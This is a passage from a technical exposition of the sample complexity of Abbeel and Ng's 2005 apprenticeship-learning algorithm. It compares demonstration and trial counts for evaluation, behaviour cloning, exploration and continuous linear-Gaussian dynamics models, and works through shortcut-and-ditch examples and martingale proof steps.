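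The calculation still adds up the errors as if they all pushed the rating in the same direction, but the errors at different pairs are largely independent, and many of them cancel. Yin and Wang (2020) use this cancellation in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*. They fit a separate table for each step and use it to rate one fixed policy from $n$ independent trials. When the data come from a policy that visits all pairs about equally often, their error is of order $\sqrt{H^2|S||A|/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They report that the simulation lemma with a simple counting argument gives only $\sqrt{H^4|S|^3|A|/n}$ in the same setting. That bound requires $H^2|S|^2$ times as many trials for the same accuracy, or 10,000 times as many in the small system.

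When a teacher is rated from its own demonstrations, the mean squared error is smaller still, of order $H^2R_{\max}^2/n$, and its leading term doesn't depend on the number of states. The variances from the $H$ steps are all parts of the variance of one total reward. That reward lies between 0 and $HR_{\max}$, so its variance is at most $H^2R_{\max}^2/4$. Bounding each step's variance separately would give a looser total of order $H^3R_{\max}^2$, because the variance at a single step can be of order $H^2R_{\max}^2$.

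*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same variance formula in a central limit theorem, which says that the rating's error approaches a normal distribution as the number of demonstrations, $n$, grows. For the small system the variance is at most $25/n$, so about 6,150 demonstrations would bring the error below 0.125 with 95% probability if the normal approximation is good by then, which it may not be. Yin and Wang's theorem applies only once $n$ exceeds $16\ln n$ divided by the probability of the rarest pair at any step. If that probability is 1 in 3,200, the theorem applies only above about 690,000 demonstrations.

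When $n$ is large, no method can do much better than Yin and Wang's, because its error matches a lower bound that Jiang and Li proved in 2016. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that this bound applies to any estimator, biased or unbiased, that has to work for every system close to the true one.

Yin and Wang also found, to their surprise, that averaging a policy's rewards is less efficient than fitting a model, even when the data come from that policy. The average is noisier because it depends on which actions the policy happened to choose. Suppose a teacher flips a fair coin to choose between one action that always earns 1 and another that always earns 0. The average reward over $n$ demonstrations varies with the coin flips. A model fitted to one demonstration of each action gives exactly 0.5, if the agent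 knows the coin is fair.

If the teacher is deterministic, this advantage disappears. The fraction of demonstrations in $s'$ at the next step is the sum, over all states, of the fraction in each state at the current step times the recorded fraction of those that moved on to $s'$. So if the model has a separate table for each step and takes its start distribution from the same demonstrations, its rating of a deterministic teacher is exactly the demonstrations' average reward. In that case 11,805 demonstrations, a billionth of the 2005 number, are enough to rate the teacher once.

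A single table for all steps, like Abbeel and Ng's, can gain more because it pools records from different moments of a trial. The size of the gain depends heavily on the system. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) compared two methods for Markov chains with finitely many states. One averages the rewards that followed each state, and the other combines data across trajectories. They found that combining data can reduce error enormously or not at all.

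Theorems with explicit constants require more demonstrations. Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, analysed a regression method that gives the same ratings as a fitted model. For a finite table, their leading error term is of order $H^2R_{\max}/\sqrt N$ when the data match the policy, where $N$ is the number of single transitions. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound. But the full upper bound has a second term, of order $|S||A|H^{3.5}/N$, with a sizeable constant. Even with the most favourable values for all the problem-dependent constants, the small system needs at least 34 million demonstrations to bring the sum of the two terms below 0.125.

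These sharper theorems assume independent trials, so they don't cover a table to which the agent keeps adding records from policies it chose along the way. For such data, Duan and Wang give a separate error bound, which the agent can calculate from its records. This bound is larger by roughly a factor of $\sqrt{|S||A|}$ and some logarithms. The guarantee for a growing table is therefore weaker, but by far less than the original thirteen orders of magnitude.

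### What it costs to copy the teacher

An agent that only wants to match the teacher could skip the model and copy the teacher's actions. For a deterministic teacher this takes remarkably few demonstrations. Suppose the teacher's policy is one of $M$ deterministic candidates, and the agent keeps any candidate that agrees with every recorded action. A candidate that would depart from the teacher in more than a fraction $\eta$ of trials survives $N$ demonstrations with probability at most $(1-\eta)^N\le e^{-\eta N}$. After $\frac1\eta\ln\frac M\delta$ demonstrations, then, every survivor very probably reproduces the teacher's whole trial in at least $1-\eta$ of runs. It loses at most $\eta HR_{\max}$, so

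$$N\;\ge\;\frac{HR_{\max}}{\alpha}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough. With ten states and two actions there are $2^{10}$ candidates, and the formula gives 100 demonstrations.

The horizon appears in the formula only through the factor $HR_{\max}$, the largest possible total reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives this kind of horizon-independent analysis for a standard training method, which picks the policy with the smallest total of $\ln(1/\pi(a\mid s))$ over the recorded actions. For deterministic candidates, this means keeping those that agree with every record.

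If the teacher's rule can change from step to step, $M$ rises to $2^{100}$ and the number of demonstrations to 724. The extra factor of about $H$ is unavoidable. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that copying such a teacher loses on the order of $|S|H^2/N$ on average when rewards are at most 1, and that no other method does better in the worst case. After $N$ demonstrations, the states the agent hasn't yet seen at a given step have a combined probability of about $|S|/N$. In those states, the agent doesn't know what the teacher would do or where any action leads, and a single mistake can lose all the remaining reward. The lower bound holds even if the agent can query the teacher in any state it reaches during $N$ trials of its own. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't see rewards, but seeing them would not obviously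 help, since the agent still wouldn't know which action leads to them.

| What the demonstrations are for | Tolerance | Demonstrations in the small system |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the teacher in the model, now and after all later data (2005 bound) | 0.125 | $1.5\times10^{13}$ |
| Rating the teacher once in the model (explicit constants, best case) | 0.125 | $3.4\times10^{7}$ |
| Averaging the teacher's rewards | 0.125 | 11,805 |
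| Copying a deterministic teacher whose rule depends on the step | 1 | 724 |
| Copying a deterministic teacher with one fixed rule | 1 | 100 |

Copying takes few demonstrations because the agent never estimates a utility. If the teacher is deterministic, seeing it act once in a state shows the agent what to do there, so halving the loss takes only twice as many demonstrations, rather than four times as many.

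Random teachers are harder to copy. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire proved that an agent that predicts the teacher's action wrongly at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step loses at most $2\sqrt\varepsilon H^2R_{\max}$. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 in the small system, the error rate has to be below 1 in 40,000. If the teacher chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, a deterministic copy is wrong half the time, and the bound is too large to be useful. Yet if that teacher is optimal, both actions must be optimal, and the copy loses nothing. Syed and Schapire's second theorem accounts for this by limiting the loss to $4\varepsilon H^3R_{\max}$ plus the amount by which the teacher falls short of the best possible policy. For a nearly optimal teacher, an error rate of 1 in 4,000 is then enough.

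Rajaraman and colleagues avoid the problem by copying the recorded action frequencies. The average loss is then of order $|S|H^2\ln N/N$, almost as low as for a deterministic teacher. But this averages over possible sets of demonstrations, so copies that happen to beat the teacher offset copies that do worse. With the coin-flipping teacher above, a single copy's utility typically differs from the teacher's by about $1/(2\sqrt N)$. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) accordingly cites a lower bound on the number of demonstrations that grows with the inverse square of the allowed loss.

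A copier that knows the transition probabilities exactly can plan its way back after a mistake, which lets Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the loss for a deterministic teacher to $|S|H^{3/2}/N$. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) showed that the exponent of $H$ cannot be lower with three or more states. For pure copying, then, a perfect model reduces the worst-case loss by a factor of only $\sqrt H$, or about three in ten-step trials. An agent that also knows the reward has a good reason to fit a model, because it could do better than the teacher.

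### When the teacher is poor

In a footnote to their main theorem, Abbeel and Ng remark that the proof requires a first model that is accurate for at least one good policy, not a good teacher. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough, as are bad demonstrations alone if they visit the good parts of the state space.

The argument also holds for any other policy $\pi_g$ that the model rates correctly, not just the teacher's. Suppose one pilot takes off well but lands badly, and another takes off badly but lands well. Copying either one gives a poor flight. A table fitted to both pilots' records covers a good take-off and a good landing, and the search can combine them as long as the first pilot's take-off ends in states from which the second has flown.

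The number of demonstrations then depends on how often they contain the pairs that $\pi_g$ visits. If one demonstration in twenty follows $\pi_g$ and the rest are useless, the agent needs about twenty times as many. (With demonstrations that never follow $\pi_g$ as a whole, the count depends on how well they cover its pairs.)

As published, the algorithm stops when a policy comes within $\alpha/2$ of the average reward in the demonstrations. If most of the demonstrations were bad, it can stop at a bad policy even though the model supports a much better one. To benefit from the footnote, the designer has to set a higher target, such as the average reward over the good demonstrations alone, if there are enough of them to measure it.

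## Policies the model overrates, and how many trials remove them

With enough demonstrations, the model's rating of the teacher stays close to the truth, whatever records the agent adds later. That takes care of $\varepsilon_1$ but not of $\varepsilon_2$, because the search may still pick a policy whose rating is far too high. Abbeel and Ng remove such policies by running them. Their algorithm has five steps:

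1. Run the teacher's policy $N_T$ times, save the records, and average the total rewards. Call the average $\bar U(\pi_T)$.
2. Fit a dynamics model to all the records saved so far.
3. Find a policy $\pi_i$ whose rating is within $\alpha/8$ of the best rating in this model.
4. Run $\pi_i$ for $k_1$ trials on the real system, save the records, and average the total rewards to get $\bar U(\pi_i)$.
5. If $\bar U(\pi_i)\ge\bar U(\pi_T)-\alpha/2$, return $\pi_i$ and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

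Step 3 includes the allowance because a planner may find only a nearly best policy in a large system. In a small finite system, the backward calculation finds the exploitation policy exactly.

Control engineers already do something similar by hand, as Abbeel and Ng point out. They build a simulator from data and design a controller that works in it. If the controller fails on the real machine, they adjust the simulator until it predicts the failure. Here the adjustment is to add the records of the failure to the data and fit the model again.

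Theorem 3 of the paper states that for finite systems, with suitable $N_T$ and $k_1$, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the algorithm returns a policy with utility at least $U(\pi_T)-\alpha$. The number of iterations is at most polynomial in the size of the system, the horizon, the largest reward and the inverse tolerances. Lemma 6 gives the explicit numbers.

### A policy that fails was overrated

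The proof requires the model to rate the teacher to within $\alpha/8$ in every iteration, which is the purpose of the demonstrations. It also requires each average return to be within $\alpha/16$ of the true utility. A large enough $k_1$ ensures this for the policies the agent tests, and a large enough $N_T$ ensures it for the teacher.

Suppose that $\pi_i$ fails the test in step 5. Its real utility then satisfies

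$$U(\pi_i)\;\le\;\bar U(\pi_i)+\frac{\alpha}{16}\;<\;\bar U(\pi_T)-\frac{\alpha}{2}+\frac{\alpha}{16}\;\le\;U(\pi_T)-\frac{3\alpha}{8}.$$

Write $\hat U_i$ for ratings in the model of iteration $i$. The search could have chosen the teacher's policy, so

$$\hat U_i(\pi_i)\;\ge\;\hat U_i(\pi_T)-\frac{\alpha}{8}\;\ge\;U(\pi_T)-\frac{\alpha}{4}.$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives $\hat U_i(\pi_i)-U(\pi_i)>\alpha/8$. The model therefore overrated every policy that fails by more than $\alpha/8$, and the records from that policy can be used to correct the model.

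If $\pi_i$ passes the test instead, then

$$U(\pi_i)\;\ge\;\bar U(\pi_i)-\frac{\alpha}{16}\;\ge\;\bar U(\pi_T)-\frac{\alpha}{2}-\frac{\alpha}{16}\;\ge\;U(\pi_T)-\frac{5\alpha}{8}.$$

This last line does not involve the model. The returned policy is good enough because the agent has measured its return, and a bad model can only increase the number of policies that fail before it. The inequalities also show that a policy that falls short of the teacher by $3\alpha/8$ or less always passes, and one that falls short by more than $5\alpha/8$ always fails. For shortfalls in between, the result depends on chance.

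### How many policies can fail

Suppose nothing is random, so each action always has the same outcome in a given state and every trial starts in the same state. One record of a state-action pair then makes the table exact for that pair. A policy that fails must have visited a pair with no earlier record, since otherwise the model would have predicted its whole trial correctly. So at most $|S||A|$ policies can fail, which is 20 in the small system with ten states and two actions. Pairs the teacher has already visited lower this limit.

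When outcomes are random, the model needs many records of each pair. By the simulation lemma, a policy overrated by $\alpha/8$ has probability at least $\alpha/(16HR_{\max})$ per trial of visiting a pair where the variation distance exceeds $\alpha/(16H^2R_{\max})$. Lemma 4, the bound on counted frequencies, limits how many visits a pair can receive while staying that inaccurate. In the small system (with $H=10$, $R_{\max}=1$, $\alpha=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, as before), the limit is about 1.24 billion visits per pair, or 25 billion for all 20 pairs. After that many visits to inaccurate pairs, every pair is modelled accurately enough that no policy can fail.

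Lemma 2 converts the visits into a number of iterations:

$$N\;\le\;\frac{32HR_{\max}}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac4\delta+\frac{64H^4R_{\max}^2|S|^3|A|}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{64H^2R_{\max}|S|^3|A|}{\alpha\delta}\right).$$

For the small system this is $7.9\times10^{12}$ iterations. The number of trials in each follows from Hoeffding's inequality, with the failure probability divided among all the averages that the agent might have to compute:

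$$k_1\;\ge\;\frac{128H^2R_{\max}^2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{8N}{\delta}\;\approx\;445{,}000.$$

The product is about $3.5\times10^{18}$ trials, which at one per second would take eight times the age of the universe.

Much of this comes from one careless step. The formula for $N$ credits each iteration with a single trial, although the agent runs 445,000, and on average at least 2,780 of those visit a badly modelled pair. If we count them all, $7.9\times10^{12}$ is a limit on the total number of *trials*. There are then far fewer averages to protect, so $k_1$ drops to about 285,000, and no more than about 28 million policies can fail. (The agent refits only at the end of an iteration, so it may visit a pair more often than necessary, but the excess is negligible here.)

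The stopping rule is also stricter than it needs to be. The theorem allows a loss of $\alpha$, but the algorithm uses only $5\alpha/8$. With a threshold of $7\alpha/8$ instead of $\alpha/2$, the returned policy would still be within $\alpha$ of the teacher, and every policy that failed would have been overrated by at least $\alpha/2$, four times the current minimum. The agent would then meet badly modelled pairs four times as often, and each pair would need about a sixteenth as many visits, so the limit would fall by a factor of about 64.

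A larger saving comes from the averaged form of the simulation lemma. If a policy is overrated by $\alpha/8$, the variation distances along one of its trials add up to at least $\alpha/(8HR_{\max})$ on average, which is $1/80$ in the small system. After $n$ visits, the distance at a pair is typically at most about $\frac12\sqrt{|S|/n}$, so all the distances that the agent ever meets at a pair with $m$ visits add up to at most about $\sqrt{|S|m}$. Over $K$ trials and all pairs, the sum is largest when the $HK$ visits are spread evenly, and then it is $|S|\sqrt{|A|HK}$. If every one of these trials used an overrated policy,

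$$\frac{\alpha K}{8HR_{\max}}\;\le\;|S|\sqrt{|A|HK},\qquad\text{so}\qquad K\;\le\;\frac{64|S|^2|A|H^3R_{\max}^2}{\alpha^2}.$$

That is about 13 million trials. The calculation assumes that the agent refits after every trial, and it ignores logarithmic factors and bad luck, so it isn't a substitute for the theorem. But it suggests that the published number of trials is more than $10^{11}$ times too high.

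Trials can correct individual mistakes very quickly. The teacher's lucky slip left the table with a success probability of 1 for an action that succeeds one time in ten. After ten trials of a policy built around that action, with one success, the estimate falls to $2/11$. If the teacher makes this slip once in a thousand demonstrations, getting ten more records of the action from demonstrations alone would have taken about 10,000 more demonstrations.

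### Shortcuts that end in a ditch

A small example shows how much the number of failures depends on the model's default for untried actions. A driver chooses once, between the teacher's road, which earns 0.8, and $n$ shortcuts, which the teacher never takes. Every shortcut ends in a ditch and earns nothing. The system's description also includes a goal that earns 1, but no action leads there.

Demonstrations make the model exact for the road. They contain no record of any shortcut, so the model uses the programmer's default for those. Suppose the default is that an unseen action reaches the goal. The model then rates every shortcut at 1 and the road at 0.8. The agent tries the first shortcut, finds the ditch, corrects that entry, and picks the second shortcut. It returns to the road only after all $n$ shortcuts have failed.

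If the default is the ditch, the model rates every shortcut at 0. The agent runs the road policy first, it passes the test, and no trial ends badly.

Theorem 3 covers both versions, and its bound on iterations must hold for any default. With 20 shortcuts, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about $4.6\times10^{10}$, while the actual number of iterations is 21 with the first default and 1 with the second. The number of trials per iteration is a more serious problem. The formula sets $k_1$ at about 379,000, so an agent that followed the algorithm exactly with the hopeful default would drive into a ditch more than seven million times.

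Nearly all of those trials are unnecessary, because the agent needs a precise average only to confirm a success. If it refitted the model after every trial, it would drive into only 20 ditches, one for each shortcut. When outcomes are random, a single bad trial may be bad luck, but a large shortfall still becomes obvious early. In the small system, about 280 trials are enough to recognize a policy whose utility is 5 below the teacher's, with the same protection against error that otherwise requires 445,000, though 280 crashes would still be too many for an engineer with one helicopter.

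### A safe result and safe trials

The guarantee of performance near the teacher's, with probability 95%, applies to the policy that the algorithm returns, not to every flight. For the policies that the agent runs before then, the guarantee only limits how many there are. Each one that fails has a true utility more than $3\alpha/8$ below the teacher's, and the proof doesn't rule out a utility of zero.

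The same gap exists in the theory of exploration without a teacher. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, count the steps at which the agent's current policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, and call an algorithm efficient if this number is polynomial. They note that the definition doesn't limit when these steps occur or how poorly the agent acts at them, so a step at which the policy is slightly more than $\varepsilon$ worse counts the same as one that wrecks the machine.

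Abbeel and Ng claim that the trials are safer in practice, but they don't prove it. They write that exploitation policies tend to be more benign, and that the procedure can be tried on an autonomous helicopter much more safely than E3. They add that a client who pays for each experiment would rather hear that the next policy is the best attempt so far than that it will only gather data.

There is good reason to expect some difference, because an exploration policy seeks out poorly known states, while an exploitation policy goes to one only if the model predicts at least about as much reward as the teacher earns. If the model correctly predicts that a manoeuvre ends badly, the agent avoids it, even if there are few records of it. Fitting a formula to the data helps with this, because records of gentle stick movements then affect a helicopter model's predictions for violent ones. At least one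 earlier helicopter model in Abbeel and Ng's project was a fitted formula like this.

A table has no such help, because its entry for an untried action is whatever the programmer typed in. With the optimistic default, the first $n$ exploitation policies in the shortcut example all drive into a ditch. Those policies were chosen to reach the goal, but they do as much damage as policies chosen to reach the ditch. The claim about benign policies therefore assumes that models, where they are wrong, seldom predict a high reward for something destructive. The search works against this assumption because it picks the policy with the highest rating. Dozens of helicopter policies never jerked the sticks back and forth, but this is evidence only that one family of models avoided one destructive mistake.

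Even the returned policy is safe only as measured by reward. Suppose that the teacher in the small system never crashes and earns 10 per trial, and that a learned policy does equally well except that it sometimes crashes at the very start and earns nothing. If it crashes in 3.75% of trials, its utility is $3\alpha/8$ below the teacher's, and it passes the test. The agent is sure to reject the policy only if it crashes in more than 6.25% of trials.

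The designer can penalize crashes more heavily, but the theorem then calls for more trials. Its rewards are non-negative, so a larger penalty means a wider range between the worst and best reward. If $\alpha$ stays the same, a range ten times as wide multiplies $k_1$ by 100 and the limit on the total number of trials by 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm measures everything by averaging, which makes rare disasters with large penalties hard to measure.

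### What the demonstrations save

Demonstrations most clearly reduce the number of trials when the alternative is blind trial and error. Langford, in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a system built like a combination lock. The states form a chain, one action in each state leads to the next, every other action leads back to the beginning, and only the last transition earns a reward. With two actions and 20 correct choices in a row, an agent that acts at random opens the lock about once in a million attempts, and each further state doubles the average number of attempts needed. The main argument for learning from a teacher in *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a commentary on the 2005 paper, is that a novice could memorize the sequence after one demonstration but would need exponentially long to find it by chance.

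Methods such as E3 don't search at random, though. According to Langford, E3 needs roughly $|S|^2|A|$ explorations, leaving out the dependence on horizon and accuracy. That number grows only polynomially, so the demonstration no longer has an exponential advantage over E3.

The proof of Lemma 6 doesn't guarantee a smaller number of trials in the worst case, because its limit of 25 billion visits is the full quota for all 20 pairs. The agent may have to learn the entire table before it matches the teacher. Kearns and Singh have the same worst case, in which E3 models the whole system, though they stress that it may finish long before that. The next table applies the published formulas to the small system. R-max measures reward per step, so its error parameter here is 0.1, equivalent to a total error of 1 over ten steps.

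| Algorithm | Visits needed per pair | Trials in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 algorithm, with every trial counted | $1.2\times10^{9}$ | $7.9\times10^{12}$ |
| R-max | $6.4\times10^{10}$ | $2.6\times10^{13}$ |
| E3, without constants and logarithms | $10^{12}$ | $10^{14}$ |

The differences between the rows, including the 2005 algorithm's apparent lead, come from the proofs and not from the demonstrations. Kearns and Singh used the older simulation lemma, which requires a far more accurate table. The proof by Brafman and Tennenholtz assumes only that the error of a counted frequency shrinks with the cube root of the number of visits, but it actually shrinks faster, with the square root.

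With the newer lemma and the same quota of visits, E3's trial count takes the same form as Abbeel and Ng's. Each exploration policy leaves the known part, and each overrated policy reaches a badly modelled pair, with a probability of order $\alpha/(HR_{\max})$. Both agents need the same total number of visits, but the teacher-based agent also needs about $1.7\times10^{13}$ demonstrations by the formula in Lemma 6.

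Later analysis of exploration did better still. Strehl and colleagues bound the number of poor steps for R-max by

$$\frac{|S|^2|A|}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6},$$

ignoring logarithms, for rewards of at most 1 with discount factor $\gamma$. If we read $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the horizon and convert Abbeel and Ng's trials into steps, the 2005 bound is of order $|S|^3|A|H^6/\alpha^3$, so it matches except for an extra factor of $|S|$. Lemma 4 is the source of that factor, because it controls each frequency separately instead of the whole distribution at once. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) went on to prove upper and lower bounds for exploration that agree up to logarithmic factors, on the assumption for the upper bound that each action has at most two possible next states.

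The 2005 algorithm thus works "without explicit exploration", but trying the policies its model overrates can serve as exploration. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) argues that when the reward is also unknown, an agent that has to estimate the dynamics from samples must explore to match its teacher. The number of samples it needs then depends on the number of states, unless one assumes more about the dynamics.

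This is not inevitable for an agent that knows the reward and only has to match the teacher. Langford cites a lower bound of order $|S||A|$ explorations, but it applies to finding a nearly *optimal* policy. The shortcut example can have any number of untried actions, and with the ditch as the default, the agent matches the teacher without trying any of them.

A small change would let E3 do the same. In its simplest form E3 receives the best achievable return as an input, and it exploits as soon as the known part of the system supports a policy with nearly that return. Replace this input with the teacher's average return, and define "known" for pairs of state and action instead of whole states. Once the demonstrations have made the teacher's frequent pairs known, the known part already supports a good enough policy, so E3 has no reason to explore. Its model treats everything outside the known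 part as worth nothing, which is the ditch default under another name. A policy's rating can then exceed its real utility only because of errors inside the known part, where the table is accurate. (Methods that rate policies pessimistically build on this idea.)

The algorithm in the 2005 paper learns an approximate model, then computes an approximate policy from it. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, the commentary on that paper, asks whether combining the two steps could make learning faster or better. It might, because maximum likelihood doesn't account for which model errors a planner would exploit, and the agent discovers those errors only by running the policies that exploit them.

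### What the agent may never find

If one of the 20 shortcuts actually leads to the goal and earns 1, an agent with the ditch as default still returns the road and never learns that the shortcut works. The agent meets the guarantee because its utility equals the teacher's, but that utility is 0.2 below the best policy's. The agent would return the teacher's road even if that road earned only 0.1.

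With the hopeful default, the agent tries the shortcuts one by one. If they come up in random order, it runs into 9.5 ditches on average before it finds the good one. The algorithm still isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, because it stops at the first one that comes close enough to the teacher. If another shortcut earned 0.8 and came up earlier, the agent would return that one.

Better analysis of the demonstrations couldn't solve this. Brafman and Tennenholtz observe that a learner without prior knowledge can't conclude that an action is good unless it tries the alternatives in the same state and compares the outcomes. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) studies agents that run only policies that are safe under every dynamics model still consistent with the data. Such an agent can gradually enlarge its set of safe policies, but it can't discover a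 safe policy if reaching it requires running one that might be unsafe. It would therefore never find the good shortcut, because driving on the road can't distinguish that shortcut from the other 19.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes the same cycle of demonstrating, fitting, planning and testing, and concludes that the quality of the teacher's demonstrations heavily limits what the learner can achieve. In a finite table, this limit depends more on which state-action pairs the demonstrations contain than on how well the teacher scores.

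If the designer raises the target in step 5 above the teacher's return, the argument about failures no longer holds. It needs the model to rate some policy correctly at or near the target, and the demonstrations ensure this only for the teacher's return. Suppose the target is 0.9 in the shortcut example, with $\alpha=0.1$ and the ditch as default. The model rates the road at 0.8, the trials confirm 0.8, and the agent goes back to step 2 with more records of the road. Because the model had not overrated the road, the new records correct nothing, so the agent drives the same road in every iteration and the procedure never ends.

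## Systems with continuous states

The bounds for tables grow with the number of states, and a helicopter has infinitely many. Its state consists of at least twelve numbers, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. Small disturbances change these numbers at every step, so the helicopter practically never returns to exactly the same state, and nearly every count $N(s,a)$ is 0 or 1. Dividing the range of each number into ten intervals and counting visits to the resulting cells would require $10^{12}$ cells, and the 2005 bound on demonstrations grows with the cube of that number.

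### A formula in place of a table

For such systems Abbeel and Ng assume that the next state follows a formula,

$$x_{t+1}=A\phi(x_t)+Bu_t+w_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, a vector of $n_S$ numbers, and $u_t$ is the action, a vector of $n_A$ control settings. The function $\phi$ turns the state into $n_S$ features and can be nonlinear, but the designer has to know it. The noise $w_t$ is Gaussian and drawn anew at each step, with the same known variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The agent has to learn the matrices $A$ and $B$, which together contain 192 numbers if there are twelve state variables and four controls.

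The formula is linear in the unknown coefficients but need not be linear in the state. *Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees* (Mania, Jordan and Recht, 2020) gives the example of a pendulum. In a short time step, its angular velocity changes by $a_1$ times the velocity (friction), plus $a_2$ times the sine of the angle (gravity), plus $a_3$ times the applied torque. The sine makes the motion nonlinear, but linear regression can still find the three coefficients.

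Abbeel and Ng require $\phi(x)$ and $u$ to have length at most 1. This caps how far the predicted next state can be from zero, which is awkward for an aircraft that can fly any distance. Mania and his co-authors face the same problem in their own model and suggest predicting the change in the state instead of the state itself.

The agent fits each row of $A$ and $B$ by regularized regression. For row $k$ it minimizes

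$$\sum_j\big(x^{(j)}_{\text{next},k}-A_k\phi(x^{(j)})-B_ku^{(j)}\big)^2+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\big(\|A_k\|^2+\|B_k\|^2\big)$$

over all recorded transitions $j$. The second term penalizes large coefficients, so there is a unique answer even when the records leave some coefficients open. If the teacher never touches one of the controls, for example, the regression sets that control's column of $B$ to zero. The model then predicts that the control does nothing, and a policy can use it freely without any effect on its rating.

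Because the agent assumes a formula, it can use each record to improve its predictions in every state. Without noise or the penalty, sixteen records with linearly independent combinations of features and controls would determine all 192 numbers, and the model would be exact even in states nobody has visited.

### From prediction errors to variation distance

The simulation lemma needs a limit on variation distance, but regression controls the error in the predicted mean of the next state. Proposition 7 of the 2005 paper connects the two. For Gaussian distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate,

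$$d_{\text{var}}\le\frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

The two distributions differ only along the line through their means, so the variation distance between them equals the probability that a standard normal variable lands in an interval of length $\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|/\sigma$ centred on zero. The standard normal density is at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so this probability is at most $\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. An error of a tenth of $\sigma$ in the mean therefore produces a variation distance of at most 0.04, in any number of dimensions.

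The noise makes this possible, because an error of a millimetre hardly matters if each step already scatters the helicopter by several centimetres. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the bound becomes useless.

It is also demanding at the accuracy the proof requires. With the horizon and tolerances of the small finite system, the limit on variation distance was 0.000625. Under Proposition 7, meeting that limit requires an error in the mean of at most $0.0016\sigma$. If the noise moves the helicopter by about a centimetre per step, the predicted mean must be accurate to within about 0.016 millimetres.

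The averaged form of the simulation lemma allows larger prediction errors. It limits the error in the teacher's rating to $\alpha/8$ if the root-mean-square prediction error along the teacher's trials is about $0.005\sigma$. After $n$ records, ordinary least squares with 192 unknowns has a mean squared error of about $192\sigma^2/n$ at the recorded points. That suggests 7.5 million records, or 750,000 demonstrations of ten steps. The comparable estimate for a table with ten states and two actions was 3.2 million. The table has 200 entries, about as many as the helicopter model has coefficients, so the number of demonstrations depends mainly on how many unknowns the model has. This rough calculation covers one fit to the teacher's data, but the algorithm keeps adding other data.

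### Why later data cannot spoil the fit

Records from one state in a table don't affect the estimates for other states, but all records in the formula affect the same $A$ and $B$. An agent that runs thousands of trials in a remote part of the state space therefore changes the coefficients that also predict the teacher's flight. As before, the agent's choice of policies makes later records depend on earlier ones.

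Instead of describing this process, Abbeel and Ng assume the worst case, in which an adversary sees everything that has happened and then picks the features and controls of each record after the demonstrations. But the adversary has to pick before the noise arrives, and cannot influence it.

The analysis takes one coordinate of the next state at a time. Write $z$ for the features and controls together, $\theta^*$ for the true row of coefficients and $y=\theta^*\!\cdot z+w$ for the recorded outcome. Take some other row $\theta$, and let $g=(\theta^*-\theta)\cdot z$ be the difference between the two predictions. On this record, the squared error of $\theta$ exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by

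$$(g+w)^2-w^2=g^2+2gw.$$

The noise has mean zero, so $\theta$ loses $g^2$ on average, whatever $z$ is. The noise can still favour $\theta$ for a while by chance.

The martingale is the tool for limiting such luck. LaLonde (2013), in *The Martingale Stopping Theorem*, informally describes it as a player's fortune in a fair game. Whatever has happened so far, the player's expected fortune after the next round equals their current fortune. Players can change their stakes in response to earlier results, but no betting system gives them an advantage.

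Lemma 8 states that, after enough demonstrations, every later fit is accurate on the teacher's trials. The proof has four steps. In the first, Abbeel and Ng consider a single inaccurate $\theta$, one for which $|g|>\varepsilon$ at some step in more than a fraction $\eta$ of the teacher's trials. Each demonstration adds more than $\eta\varepsilon^2$ to $\theta$'s expected deficit, which is therefore at least $N_T\eta\varepsilon^2$ after $N_T$ demonstrations. (The penalty term can offset only a fixed amount.) Subtracting the expected loss from each record leaves a fair game. Azuma's inequality limits the winnings in such a game: if no round can change the fortune by more than $c$, the chance of being $b$ ahead after $n$ rounds is at most $\exp(-b^2/(2nc^2))$. Chance gains therefore grow roughly with $\sqrt{N_T}$, too slowly to offset a deficit that grows with $N_T$.

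The second step deals with the adversary's data. Imagine a gambler who starts with a fortune of 1 and whose fortune each new record multiplies by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{g^2+2gw}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The average of this factor over the Gaussian noise is exactly 1 for every value of $g$. The adversary controls $g$, which is the stake, but can't make the game favourable. By the stopping theorem, a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 and can't go into debt reaches a fortune of $M$ with probability at most $1/M$, since otherwise the average fortune would exceed 1. For $\theta$ to do better than $\theta^*$ by a margin $a$ on the later data, the fortune has to reach $\exp(a/(2\sigma^2))$, so the probability that this ever happens is at most $\exp(-a/(2\sigma^2))$. (The exponent in the conference paper lacks the 2, which doesn't affect the argument.) For a margin of $20\sigma^2$, the probability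 is at most 1 in 22,000, however long the adversary plays.

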